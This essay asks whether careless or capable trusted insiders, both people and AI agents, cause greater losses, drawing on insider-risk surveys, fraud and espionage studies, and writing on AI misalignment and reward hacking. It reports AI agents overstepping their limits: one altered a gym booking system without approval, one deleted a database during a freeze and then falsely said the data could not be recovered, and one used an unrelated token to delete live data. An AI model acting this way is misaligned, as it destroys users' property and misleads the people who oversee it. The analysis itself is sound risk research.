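# Whether capable trusted agents or careless ones pose the greater risk

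## Insiders, carelessness and what "greater risk" means

An insider is a person or AI agent that has, or once had, legitimate access to an organisation's systems, money or secrets. Most insiders never do any harm. Of those who do, some make mistakes and others turn against the organisation, and employers and security officials have long asked which group is the bigger danger. The same question now applies to AI systems, because companies and governments give them passwords, payment authority and standing permission to change live records, often with nobody watching each step.

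The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses a similarly wide definition for people. In its *Defining Insider Threats*, an insider is any person who "has or had authorized access to or knowledge ..." an organisation's resources, which includes contractors, vendors and repair staff as well as employees. The words "or had" extend the definition to people who have lost their access but still know the systems. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Cappelli and colleagues, 2005) describes one such person, a software developer who had lost his job. Three weeks later, he used a former coworker's username and password to get back into the company's network and deface its web pages. He later returned and falsified 4,000 pricing records.

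### The kinds of insider that surveys count

Surveys usually sort insider incidents by who caused them. The Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026), a study of 354 organisations sponsored by the security company DTEX, attributes about half of all incidents to careless or negligent staff and the rest to malicious staff and thieves using stolen credentials.

A careless insider causes harm through a mistake or neglect, without intending to. CISA divides careless insiders into accidental and negligent ones. An accidental insider makes a slip, such as mistyping an email address and sending a confidential document to a competitor. Negligent insiders generally know the security rules but choose to ignore them, for instance by letting someone follow them through a secure door or dismissing reminders to install an update. A malicious insider deliberately misuses access for gain, revenge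 or a cause.

The credential thief is really an outsider. The Ponemon Institute itself describes "external actors" who steal a legitimate user's login, commonly through phishing (fraudulent messages that trick the user into giving it away). Nobody hired or trusted the thief, so losses from stolen credentials are a poor guide to whether trusted agents do more damage through neglect or by design. The comparison from here on therefore excludes them. This probably makes careless staff look slightly less harmful, since a phishing email works only when an employee falls for it, and CISA counts that click as an accident.

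Knowing rule-breaking, which means deliberately crossing a known limit to get a task done, fits badly into any of these categories. For example, an employee might copy customer files to a personal laptop to finish a report on time, knowing it's against the rules but meaning no harm. CISA's scheme would class this as negligence, and the Ponemon Institute likewise includes failure to follow data policies under negligence. A survey total for negligence therefore includes both absent-minded people and people who chose to break a rule, and you can't tell from the total how many there were of each.

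### Competence, access and motive

People who explain an incident after the fact easily confuse the culprit's competence, access and motive. Competence is skill at the work. Access is what an insider can read, change, spend or destroy. Motive is a reason to do harm. CISA's account of motive focuses on personal gain and on grievance, a perceived wrong usually related to work, such as losing a promotion to someone else, not getting a bonus or being dismissed. Some insiders act for a cause instead.

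An agent's competence, access and intent can vary independently. A trainee may hold the password to everything because the firm never set up separate accounts, and a resentful expert may have no access to anything worth damaging. But competence and access tend to rise together, because organisations give wide access and light supervision to people who have proved competent. This produces capable trusted agents, such as senior engineers or AI systems with strong records. When such an agent causes a large loss, skill and access have usually both contributed, so an investigator who attributes the whole loss to skill will overestimate how much skill mattered.

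Carelessness and incompetence overlap, but they differ. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) applies a model of trustworthiness from research on human trust to AI systems. The model's parts are benign intentions, integrity, competence (being able to do what the job requires) and consistency (reliably doing what one has undertaken to do). On this model, a careless expert is high in competence and low in consistency. An example is a database administrator with twenty years' experience who stops testing the backups because they have never failed. A new recruit who tests them every night but follows the wrong procedure is high in consistency and low in competence. Training would help the recruit but do little for the administrator, who already knows how to test backups.

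### Four meanings of "greater risk"

Someone who calls one kind of insider "the greater risk" may mean that it causes the most incidents, the largest total loss, the largest average loss or the largest single loss. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. The usual way to combine the two is to multiply them:

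expected loss = number of incidents per period × average severity

Severity here means the size of the loss from a single incident. Suppose a company reviews ten years of incidents and finds the following.

| Who caused the incidents | Incidents in ten years | Average loss | Total loss | Largest single loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless office staff | **1,000** | $2,000 | $2 million | $40,000 |
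| Careless system administrators | 50 | $100,000 | **$5 million** | $600,000 |
| Malicious insiders | 3 | **$1 million** | $3 million | $1.2 million |
| Knowing rule-breakers | 20 | $200,000 | $4 million | **$3 million** |

Office staff cause by far the most incidents. The administrators, who are skilled and have wide access, cost the most overall. Their five incidents a year at $100,000 each make an expected loss of $500,000 a year, compared with $200,000 for the office staff. The average malicious incident costs ten times as much as the average lapse by an administrator, but the worst day of the decade was caused by someone who bypassed a control to meet a deadline. Which group poses the greater risk therefore depends on whether "greater risk" means more incidents, a higher expected yearly loss, a higher average loss per incident or the worst single day.

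Rare, severe incidents do more total harm than common, mild ones only if they are more severe by a larger factor than they are less frequent. In the example, office slips are about 333 times as frequent as malicious acts, but each malicious act costs 500 times as much as a slip, so malicious acts cost more in total. If the office staff had made 2,000 slips instead of 1,000, the slips would have cost more.

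The right measure depends on the decision. A manager who sets the yearly budget for training and repairs needs the expected loss. An owner whose company could not survive a single $3 million loss has to look at the last column, because an average can mislead. Without their one disaster, the rule-breakers' average loss falls from $200,000 to about $53,000. Statisticians call this pattern, in which a few very large losses make up much of the total, a heavy tail.

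### Why an AI agent counts as an insider

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools and accounts, over many steps, with little human direction. Where a chatbot might draft a contract for someone to read, an agent can negotiate it by email, approve it and release the payment. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an organisation that has given a procurement agent of this kind broad access to its financial systems, email and contract files. The agencies warn that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce.

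Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer made an early comparison between AI systems and human insiders in *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a January 2025 commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence and security think tank. They defined an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and observed that the definition still works if "person" is replaced with "entity". They argued that AI systems, like people, vary in trustworthiness and can cause harm unwittingly or intentionally. They expected AI insiders to be harder to find than human ones, because an AI system can take in more information and is better at spotting patterns in it. But most AI systems, they said, had little ability to act directly on physical objects, and would have to work through something like an infrastructure control system to sabotage equipment. The word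 "betrays" doesn't fit accidents such as typing errors well, however, and a definition based on access alone avoids the question of whether software can betray anyone.

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) give such a definition in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memorandum from the AI-testing organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network. They reduce the official American definitions to two elements: authorised access, and actions that can damage national security, whether or not the insider intends the damage. An AI model can meet both, and the US Department of War already runs models on classified networks. But most of the official definitions still refer to "a person" or "personnel", so existing programmes for detecting insiders may not cover AI.

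Official guidance has been slow to close that gap. In September 2026 CISA revised its guide to insider threats for the first time since 2020. According to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026), the new material on AI covers staff who corrupt a model's training data or expose secrets through unapproved AI tools, and outsiders who deceive staff with deepfakes. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) notes that CISA did not address the risk that AI agents themselves create, although some security executives already count them as insiders.

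Outsiders can also hijack an AI agent by stealing its login keys or planting instructions in an email it will read. These attacks are similar to stealing a person's credentials and fall outside the comparison for the same reason.

### Misalignment, reward hacking and the assumption under test

Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of ends that its developers or users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues define it by behaviour, as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, so calling a system misaligned does not imply that it has feelings or resents anyone. This propensity plays the role in an AI agent that motive plays in a person.

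Reward hacking means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes an early example in which a program playing a boat-racing game sped in circles collecting power-ups and never finished the race. More recent AI agents have tampered with the automated tests that check their code.

Neither term describes a lack of skill, so both bear on the common assumption that AI failures come mainly from incompetence. On that assumption, a model fails because it misunderstood the request, made something up or lost its place, and a better model would have got it right. If so, careless or untrained staff would be the right comparison, and each gain in skill would make it safer to widen an agent's access.

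A small incident in Australia does not fit the assumption well. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted a news report about an AI assistant that had altered a gym's booking system without approval to reserve classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. It achieved what its user had requested. A less able assistant would probably have failed to get the booking, leaving the other customer on the waiting list.

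In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind go further and judge severe harm from mistakes to be significantly less likely than severe harm from misalignment or human misuse, since ordinary testing and safety engineering already hold human mistakes in check. They define a mistake as an AI system causing harm without realising it, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. Misalignment means that the system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, though they use "knowingly" broadly enough to include a learned bias. Their second line of defence treats the AI system as an "untrusted insider". Their judgement is a forecast, and it concerns only incidents large enough to harm humanity significantly, so mistakes could still cause most of a company's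 financial losses.

There are three views on this question. The first is that carelessness is the greater risk, in AI agents as in people. The second is that capable trusted agents are, because one agent with both skill and wide access can do damage that many careless ones could not. The third is that the worst case is a capable agent that means no harm but knowingly breaks the rules to finish its task, as the gym assistant may have done.

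## The case that careless agents are the greater risk

Almost everyone who works for an organisation makes mistakes, but very few people set out to harm it. If the average mistake costs about as much as the average malicious act, carelessness must cost more in total. Larry Ponemon (2026), in *Lessons Learned from the 2026 Global Cost of Insider Risks*, concludes that organisations should focus first on negligent insiders because they cause most incidents. Surveys by his research firm, the Ponemon Institute, are the main evidence for this view.

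### What the Ponemon Institute found

The Ponemon Institute interviewed 8,750 IT and security staff at 354 organisations for its 2026 study. It counted 7,490 incidents and attributed 53% to careless or negligent staff, 27% to malicious insiders and 20% to credential thieves.

| Cause | Incidents per year | Cost per incident | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless insiders | 13.8 | $747,107 | $10.3 million |
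| Malicious insiders | 6.3 | $742,125 | $4.7 million |
| Credential thieves | 5.3 | $842,462 | $4.5 million |

Excluding credential thieves, careless insiders account for about 69% of both the incidents and the cost. A careless incident and a malicious one differ in cost by only $4,982, so careless insiders cost organisations more than twice as much in total because they cause more than twice as many incidents.

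Security staff seem to worry least about the type of insider threat that causes the most incidents. In Ponemon Institute's *2022 Cost of Insider Threats Global Report*, careless insiders caused 56% of incidents, but only 21% of respondents were most concerned about them. Another 24% were most concerned about malicious insiders, and 55% about a hacker stealing an employee's credentials.

Many of the careless incidents probably involved deliberate choices. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m* lists the main causes in the 2026 study as personal webmail, file-sharing sites and unapproved AI tools, which people mostly use on purpose. An earlier edition, Ponemon Institute's *Cost Of Insider Risks Global Report* (2023), tried to separate mistakes from neglect. In that edition, 35% of respondents named a genuine mistake as the most likely cause of an insider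 incident, and 15% named carelessness or inattention.

### Why careless incidents now cost as much as malicious ones

The average malicious incident used to cost much more than the average careless one, about two and a half times as much in Ponemon Institute's *Cost of Insider Threats* (2020). The table below shows both costs across six editions. The 2023 figure for careless incidents is the annual cost divided by the number of incidents, and the 2025 figures come from *Insider Threat Statistics*, a compilation by the security company Bright Defense.

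| Edition | Careless incident | Malicious incident | Malicious ÷ careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $277,557 | $614,192 | 2.2 |
| 2020 | $307,111 | $755,760 | 2.5 |
| 2022 | $484,931 | $648,062 | 1.3 |
| 2023 | about $510,000 | $701,500 | 1.4 |
| 2025 | $676,517 | $715,366 | 1.1 |
| 2026 | $747,107 | $742,125 | 1.0 |

The gap in average cost between malicious and careless incidents closed between 2020 and 2026 because careless incidents became 143% more expensive. The average cost of a malicious incident fell by only about 2%.

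The institute's breakdown by activity gives a clue to the reason. In 2020 a careless incident cost $49,441 to investigate and $75,903 to contain (stop the damage from spreading), while a malicious one cost $114,524 and $175,962. By 2022 the two kinds cost almost the same to investigate ($121,511 and $126,545) and to contain ($151,311 and $149,814). About 90% of the remaining cost gap came from remediation, the repair of systems and damaged data, which cost $12,611 after a careless incident and $159,636 after a malicious one.

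Security teams may have begun to treat every incident alike. When someone sends 10,000 customer records to a private email address, the team does not know at first whether the sender is a thief or someone who wants to work from home, so it has to run the same investigation either way. The average cost of containment across all types of incident also rose, from $179,209 in 2023 to $211,021 in DTEX's *Ponemon Cybersecurity Report* (2025) and $247,587 in 2026.

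Accounting may also explain some of the change. The institute includes a share of an organisation's spending on monitoring technology in the cost of its incidents. According to DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* (2026), organisations spent about 19% of their IT security budgets on insider risk in 2025, compared with 8.2% two years earlier. If organisations spread that money evenly over their incidents, it raises the cost of the cheaper ones by a larger percentage and brings the averages closer in relative terms.

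Mistakes may also do more damage than they used to. Help Net Security's *The $19.5 million insider risk problem* describes employees who paste source code, legal documents and strategic plans into public AI tools. But these tools can't explain most of the change, because the ratio had already fallen from 2.5 to 1.3 in interviews that ended in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. The sample also grew from 204 organisations in 2020 to 354 in 2026, so some of the change may reflect which companies took part.

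### Limits of the survey evidence

DTEX, which sponsored the 2026 study, sells software for managing insider risk. It publicised the results with an estimate that dedicated insider-risk programmes avoid $8.2 million in costs a year. DTEX gains from a high total cost, but it has no obvious reason to prefer that careless staff account for most of it rather than malicious staff.

The sample is a bigger problem. The institute studied only organisations that had suffered at least one material insider incident, so its averages overstate what a typical organisation should expect. It could also count only the incidents that somebody had noticed. Someone who emails a spreadsheet to the wrong customer often hears about it within the hour, while someone who copies designs for a competitor tries to hide it. The institute describes malicious insiders as harder to detect than outside attackers. Its count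 of malicious incidents is therefore probably too low, and the most successful thefts are the most likely to be missing.

The cost figures are less exact than they look. According to the 2020 edition, the institute asked participants to mark estimates for a four-week period on a number line, rather than asking for accounting records, and scaled the results up to a year. The edition also says that the sampling doesn't allow margins of error. A difference of $4,982 between two averages of about $745,000 is therefore meaningless, and it is safest to conclude that the costs are similar. The 2026 counts are also not fully consistent. Dividing 7,490 incidents among 354 organisations gives about 21 each, but the averages for the three types add up to 25.4.

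Most importantly, the costs are largely those of responding to an incident, which the institute adds up across seven activities, from monitoring and investigation to remediation. It also tries to estimate wider losses, but lost revenue made up only 7% of the total in the 2022 edition. If an engineer took a design to a rival that then won the market, most of the damage would come years after the institute's interview. Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication, cites an IBM report on data breaches that puts the average malicious-insider incident at $4.92 million, more than six times the Ponemon figure. The two averages don't contradict each other, because IBM's covers data breaches, which are more serious cases. But they show how far the apparent tie in cost between carelessness and malice depends on what researchers count.

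The survey also contains no ruinous loss. Among the 204 organisations in the 2020 edition, the highest insider cost for a whole year was $26.99 million. One very large fraud could cost many times that, and the survey averages aren't enough to calculate how large or frequent such losses would have to be to reverse the ranking.

### Evidence from breach records

The best independent check on the frequencies is the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* from Verizon, the American telecoms company. It pools case records from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic investigators, police forces and insurers, rather than relying on staff to estimate costs. It covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025, counting a case as a breach only if data definitely reached someone unauthorised.

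Errors caused 1,750 of those breaches and misuse of privileges by insiders caused 766, a ratio of about 2.3 to 1. That is close to the Ponemon Institute's ratio of 2.2 to 1, although the two sources used quite different methods. The most common errors were sending data to the wrong recipient, putting a database online without proper access controls, and losing a device or document. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026) attributes 25%, 12% and 8% of all breaches in the last three editions to errors, and 8%, 7% and 3% to misuse. Both shares fell as outside attacks grew.

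The motives for misuse strengthen the case further. Verizon lists convenience as a motive in 60% of misuse breaches, financial gain in 33%, and espionage and grudges in 4% each. In a typical convenience case, an employee emails company data to a personal account to work from home. If the 60% holds for all 766 breaches, only about 306 did not involve convenience, and errors outnumbered them by nearly six to one. However, the employees in the convenience cases broke their employer's rules, so adding those cases to the careless total counts deliberate acts as carelessness.

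Verizon's figures also have gaps. Its breach counts leave out insiders who delete records or divert payments without disclosing any data. In the wider category of security incidents, which includes damage to data and systems, errors outnumber misuse by only 1,757 to 1,141. Verizon gives no average cost for either group, and it notes that malicious insiders with privileged access can occasionally do at least as much damage as an outside attack.

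Skilled staff also make many of the errors. Developers, system administrators and ordinary users head Verizon's list of the people responsible, and Verizon notes that developers and administrators can do more damage because they have access to more data. In contrast, the Ponemon Institute's respondents in 2023 rated sales and customer service as the riskiest functions and IT as one of the safest, but most of them worked in IT.

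*Unintentional Insider Threats* (2013), by the insider-threat team at CERT, a security research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, helps explain why competent people make such errors. The team collected 35 cases in which insiders had caused harm without malicious intent, and sorted them into four kinds: accidental disclosure (about half the cases), falling for malicious software or phishing, careless disposal of paper records, and loss of portable equipment. Drawing on research into human error, the team identified heavy workloads, stress, fatigue and badly designed systems as causes. Thirty-five cases are too few to show how common each kind is, and under this report's definition of an insider, the phishing cases belong with credential theft. But the causes still matter here, because a tired expert using a confusing control panel can make the same mistake as a new recruit.

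Working conditions are probably only part of the explanation. Several of Verizon's contributors have found that a small group of employees commits a disproportionate share of policy violations, even unintentional ones. If so, an organisation could reduce its losses by retraining or restricting a few people, and the expected loss from each of the other employees would be below the average.

### Why AI harm might look like ordinary accidents

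The same reasoning applies to AI agents. Every agent makes mistakes, whatever its goals, so the number of mistakes grows with the number of agents. A post by the training company QA for ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security professionals, argues that excessive permissions, poor oversight and unclear limits are enough for AI systems to cause catastrophe, even without a motive. It also says that agents often run with all the permissions of the employee who uses them, so one careless instruction can set off a long series of actions.

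Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the fullest case for expecting ordinary accidents in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades and remained under human control. They argue that organisations adopt new technology slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and that a system has to perform minor tasks reliably before anyone trusts it with important ones. An AI that took an instruction to destructive extremes would therefore fail early, when it could do little harm, and would never get the access it needed to cause a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment as the most speculative of the risks they discuss. To deal with accidents, they favour familiar methods such as testing, monitoring, backup systems and limits on access. Research on erratic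 errors, such as the "hot mess" study by Hägele and colleagues (2026), also gives their view some support.

This argument depends on early failures showing what later ones will look like. An agent that behaves well while its work is easy to check might behave differently with more access, and its good record would be the reason it was given that access. Shah and colleagues expect the most severe harm to come from misalignment or misuse. The two sides disagree about whether the methods that catch mistakes will also catch an agent that knowingly acts against its developer's intent.

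There is good evidence that even the best models remain unreliable at simple things. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 544 questions that people find easy, starting from questions that at least one model had answered wrongly. The best five of the 18 models they tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and close variants of the same question. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text.

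Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. An employer who gives an agent a trial run faces the same problem, since a model that succeeds at a task can fail when the task is slightly reworded. Small error rates also build up over long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is about 37%. In practice the figure is often better because agents notice and repair many of their errors, but they can't repair some, such as deleting a database that has no backup.

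The exam is limited evidence about agents. Its questions started from known failures, so they are harder for models than everyday questions that look equally difficult, and a wrong answer about a picture does no damage. The exam shows that capable models still make mistakes a careful person would avoid, but it doesn't measure how often those mistakes cause serious harm.

### Three coding agents that deleted live data

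Some of the evidence comes from incidents involving coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's behalf. In early 2026 Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course site DataTalks.Club, was using Anthropic's Claude Code to move another website to Amazon's cloud service. He was using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud equipment according to a file listing what already exists. Grigorev had changed computers and left the file behind, so Terraform treated the account as empty and started to build duplicates. He asked the agent to remove them. After he supplied the old file, which also listed his live course site, the agent ran a command that deletes everything on the list. This deleted the site's database, including two and a half years of students' work, and the automatic backups. Amazon restored the data about a day later from a copy Grigorev had been unable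 to see. He blamed himself for letting the agent run such commands without checking them.

The agent was careless in the way a hurried engineer might be. It was doing what Grigorev had asked and had his permission to delete things, but it didn't check what was on the list.

"Careless" is a less apt description of Replit's AI agent, which builds applications. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-industry community SaaStr, was testing the agent and had told it to make no further changes. It nevertheless deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then told him that the data could not be restored, but he was able to restore it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised to separate development databases from live ones.

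People would question whether an employee who deleted a database during a freeze and then gave the owner false information about recovering it had merely been careless. The agent may have lost track of the instruction, as a distracted person might, or it may have processed the instruction and acted against it, and the outcome doesn't show which. The agent told Lemkin that it had "panicked", but a language model's explanation of its own action is text generated in answer to a question, and is weak evidence of what caused the action.

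A case from April 2026 combines both kinds of failure. Jer Crane, the founder of the car-rental software company PocketOS, reported that the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. The agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials, which it tried to fix by deleting a storage volume. It assumed, without checking, that the volume belonged only to the test environment. It deleted the volume using an access token it had found in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the hosting company, Railway, had not limited what such a token could do. Railway later recovered the data.

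In the PocketOS incident, the agent's mistaken assumption about the volume was careless. But the agent also took a token from an unrelated file and used it for something nobody had approved, which most managers would call a breach of the rules if a human employee did it. Recording the incident as negligence in a survey, because nobody intended harm, would leave out that breach. These cases are also a poor basis for estimating how often agents destroy data, because the owners of all three databases chose to publicise them, and nobody knows how many similar tasks ended well or how many failures stayed private.

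### How access limits the harm from a blunder

The main reply to the careless-agent view is that a blunder can do only as much harm as the agent's access allows. If Replit had already separated its databases, the same commands would have destroyed some test data and delayed Lemkin by a few minutes. If Railway had limited the PocketOS token to web addresses, the attempt to delete the volume would have failed. None of the three agents would have needed to be more careful. Similarly, the companies in the Ponemon Institute's survey can suffer more than a dozen careless incidents a year and stay in business because most employees can't reach anything whose loss would ruin the company.

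Defenders of the careless-agent view can answer that organisations are not limiting access in this way. In the 2026 survey, nearly half the respondents said they could see little or nothing of what their AI agents were doing, and according to DTEX only 19% of organisations classed agents as equivalent to human insiders. As long as this continues, agents' mistakes will sometimes be very expensive and will be far more common than sabotage.

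But accepting this answer means giving up part of the original claim. An agent that can delete a company's live database usually has that power because someone judged it good enough to trust with the work. The worst careless incidents then come from capable trusted agents, and the many blunders by people and programs with little access matter much less than one would expect from their number. The PocketOS case also weakens the answer, because Crane's company had not given the agent the access it used. The agent found the token while trying to finish its task, so a limit that would have contained a simple blunder did not stop an agent that could look for a way around it.

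## The case that capable, trusted agents are the greater risk

People who hold this view argue that betrayals can do worse damage than mistakes and are harder to undo, though they usually accept that mistakes are more common. Someone who deletes a file by mistake has no reason to stop a colleague restoring it, and DataTalks.Club, SaaStr and PocketOS all eventually got back the data that coding agents had deleted. An able insider who wants to do harm can destroy the backups first, choose the worst moment and hide the evidence. Trust makes this easier because it usually brings wide access and light supervision.

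The evidence comes mostly from studies of people who sabotaged, defrauded or spied on the organisations they worked for.

### Sabotage by technical staff

In a 2005 study, Keeney and colleagues at the US Secret Service and CERT examined 49 incidents of computer sabotage between 1996 and 2002. All were at American organisations that the government counts as critical infrastructure, such as telecoms companies, banks and public agencies. The team found the cases by searching news reports, court databases and the Secret Service's own fraud investigations. They traced each case back from the damage to when the insider first thought of causing it. They included only insiders whose main goal was to sabotage the organisation or harm a particular person, not those who mainly wanted money or information.

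Most of the saboteurs were skilled, with 86% in technical posts, most often as system administrators (38%) or programmers (21%). When hiring them, employers gave 57% administrator access, which allows someone to change or delete almost anything on a system, and gave another 33% some other privileged access. Nine in ten therefore started with more control over the computers than an ordinary employee has.

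Former employees and contractors made up 59% of the saboteurs, and only 43% of the group still had authorised access when they attacked. The rest got in through accounts their employers had forgotten to close, colleagues' passwords or hidden accounts they had set up earlier. One man had created remote-access accounts in the names of his supervisor, the chief financial officer and a vice president without telling them. After the company dismissed him, he used these accounts to log in unnoticed for two weeks before he attacked.

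Before the attack, 85% of the saboteurs had a grievance, nearly always about work, and 84% acted at least partly for revenge. Dismissal was the most common trigger (47%), followed by disputes with an employer (20%) and demotions or transfers (13%). Most of the insiders (62%) planned their attacks in advance.

In 61% of cases the insider used only simple methods, such as ordinary commands, physical damage or talking someone into giving away information. One employer closed a dismissed administrator's account but forgot to remove his remote access or change the system's master password, and he shut the system down for three days. The other 39% used more advanced tools, including logic bombs, which are hidden programs that do damage at a set time or after a set event. The high share of simple attacks suggests that access and inside knowledge often mattered more than technical skill.

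Most of the attacks were also fairly cheap. The table shows how much the organisations lost.

| Financial loss | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| None | 19% |
| $1 to $20,000 | 42% |
| $20,001 to $50,000 | 9% |
| $50,001 to $100,000 | 11% |
| $100,001 to $200,000 | 2% |
| $200,001 to $300,000 | 7% |
| $1,000,001 to $5,000,000 | 9% |
| More than $10,000,000 | 2% |

These percentages fit a total of about 45 organisations, which would put four in the $1 million to $5 million band and one above $10 million. Even if every smaller loss was at the top of its band, those five organisations suffered at least 86% of the combined loss. The typical saboteur did less financial damage than the Ponemon Institute's average careless employee, although the two studies counted costs differently and were many years apart. The argument that capable insiders are the greater risk therefore depends on the few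 who caused very large losses.

### The logic bomb at a defence manufacturer

In the most expensive attack that Keeney and colleagues describe in detail, the attacker was a system administrator who had built a defence manufacturer's computer network and ran it alone. He resented that his role shrank as the company grew. He moved the software that ran the company's manufacturing onto a single server, then intimidated a coworker into handing over the only backup tapes. According to another summary in the study, apparently of the same case, the coworker was the human resources manager, who knew that the company was about to fire the administrator.

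The company dismissed him for abusing his colleagues. A logic bomb he had planted earlier then deleted the last copy of the software. The company put the damage at more than $10 million and laid off about 80 people. Cappelli, Moore and Shaw (2006), in *A Risk Mitigation Model*, mention a case with the same losses in which the saboteur had worked for the company for eleven years and nearly put it out of business.

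A careless colleague might have deleted as much with one wrong command, but would not have collected the tapes beforehand, so the company could have restored the software from them. The administrator could prepare this way because he knew which software the company could not work without and had the authority to put it all in one place. Anyone who noticed could have taken it for routine tidying.

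Background checks at hiring would not always catch such people, because some turn against their employers only after years of good work. Keeney and colleagues describe a database expert with more than four years of excellent reviews, whose managers had nominated her for executive training. She complained that male colleagues were making sexual remarks and overruling her technical decisions. Human resources took no action, her reviews worsened and her employer demoted her. After resigning, she learned that her old employer had sent only the bad reviews to her new one. She used a shared account to delete crucial data. The backups happened to be faulty, and 115 employees spent a total of 1,800 hours recovering and re-entering the data.

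Her case also suggests that luck greatly affects how much harm an attack does. With working backups, the organisation might have lost only a few hours to the same attack by the same expert.

### Fraud losses by rank, tenure and education

Fraud, like sabotage, is deliberate harm, and it provides a much larger set of cases. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 frauds in 143 countries and territories. The association asked its certified examiners to describe the largest insider fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. It accepted only completed investigations in which the examiner was reasonably sure who was responsible.

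The association sorted the cases by the perpetrator's rank, length of service and education. The median loss rises steadily with each.

| Perpetrator | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Rank** | | |
| Employee | 41% | $50,000 |
| Manager | 41% | $125,000 |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 |
| **Time with the organisation** | | |
| Less than 1 year | 10% | $50,000 |
| 1 to 5 years | 45% | $100,000 |
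| 6 to 10 years | 23% | $138,000 |
| More than 10 years | 21% | $200,000 |
| **Education** | | |
| High school or less | 18% | $55,000 |
| Some university | 20% | $100,000 |
| University degree | 47% | $145,000 |
| Postgraduate degree | 15% | $234,000 |

The gap between ranks is too broad to be explained by a few very large cases. Three-quarters of the frauds by owners and executives cost at least $96,000, nearly twice the median for ordinary employees. A quarter of their frauds cost $3.2 million or more, compared with $305,000 or more for the same share of employees' frauds.

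Rank roughly measures authority, tenure measures how long the organisation has had to come to trust someone, and education is a crude measure of skill. The results for all three fit this view, but they aren't independent evidence, because senior people tend to have served longer and to hold more degrees. ACFE reports each measure separately, so its tables can't show how much each one adds. ACFE suggests that better-educated fraudsters cause larger losses because they hold more complex jobs with access to more resources.

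Organisations also punish senior fraudsters less severely. They dismissed 75% of the employees who had committed fraud but only 52% of the owners and executives who had. They imposed no punishment on 2% of these employees, compared with 12% of these owners and executives. Part of this difference is unavoidable, since owners are unlikely to dismiss themselves.

The size of the executives' losses may be partly due to how the association counts them. When someone falsifies a company's accounts, the association records the full misstatement as the loss, because the actual losses to investors, lenders and others are hard to work out. If a manager inflates revenue by $5 million, it is recorded as a $5 million fraud, even if the company itself lost much less. Falsified accounts featured in 20% of the cases from executive and upper management and in no more than 9% of those from any other large department.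 This method inflates the executives' figures, but it probably can't explain the whole gap, since most of their cases didn't involve falsified accounts.

Each examiner also described only their largest fraud case, which pushes up every median in the table and probably increases the proportion of executives, because an examiner who has investigated one executive and ten cashiers will usually write about the executive. The table is therefore weaker evidence of how often each group commits fraud than of the larger losses caused by senior fraudsters.

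### Spies with security clearances

Espionage depends on trust even more directly, because a government must trust people before it shows them secrets. The US Defense Department created its personnel security research centre, PERSEREC, in 1986, after the arrest of John Walker, a Navy radioman who had worked with secret codes and spied for about 20 years. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) uses the centre's database to analyse 209 Americans who had committed espionage or related offences.

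When they began spying, 95 of the 209 held a Top Secret clearance or higher, and another 43 held a lower clearance. Sixty-two had no clearance, and the status of the other nine is unknown. More than half of the 62 still depended on somebody's authorised access, so they are weaker evidence than they seem against the idea that trusted people are the danger. Twenty-one of them had an accomplice with current access to secrets, and 12 sold or passed on what they remembered or had kept from a former job with access. One more, Nathaniel Nicholson, carried messages to Russian agents for his father Jim, a former CIA officer imprisoned for espionage.

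The proportion of spies without a clearance has risen from 18% of those who began before 1980 to 43% of those who began in 1990 or later. Part of the rise may be because the authorities have increasingly treated offences such as illegal exports and the theft of trade secrets as espionage, and people can often commit these without a clearance. Still, a clearance is a less reliable sign of a potential spy than it used to be.

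Spies who succeeded seem to have been more experienced than those who failed. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947–2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002), an earlier study from the same centre, looked at 150 spies. The authorities caught about a quarter of them before they could pass on anything. The spies who did pass on information were older, better educated and more often civilians. Many of the failures were young servicemen in the 1980s. About a fifth of the known cases lasted five years or more.

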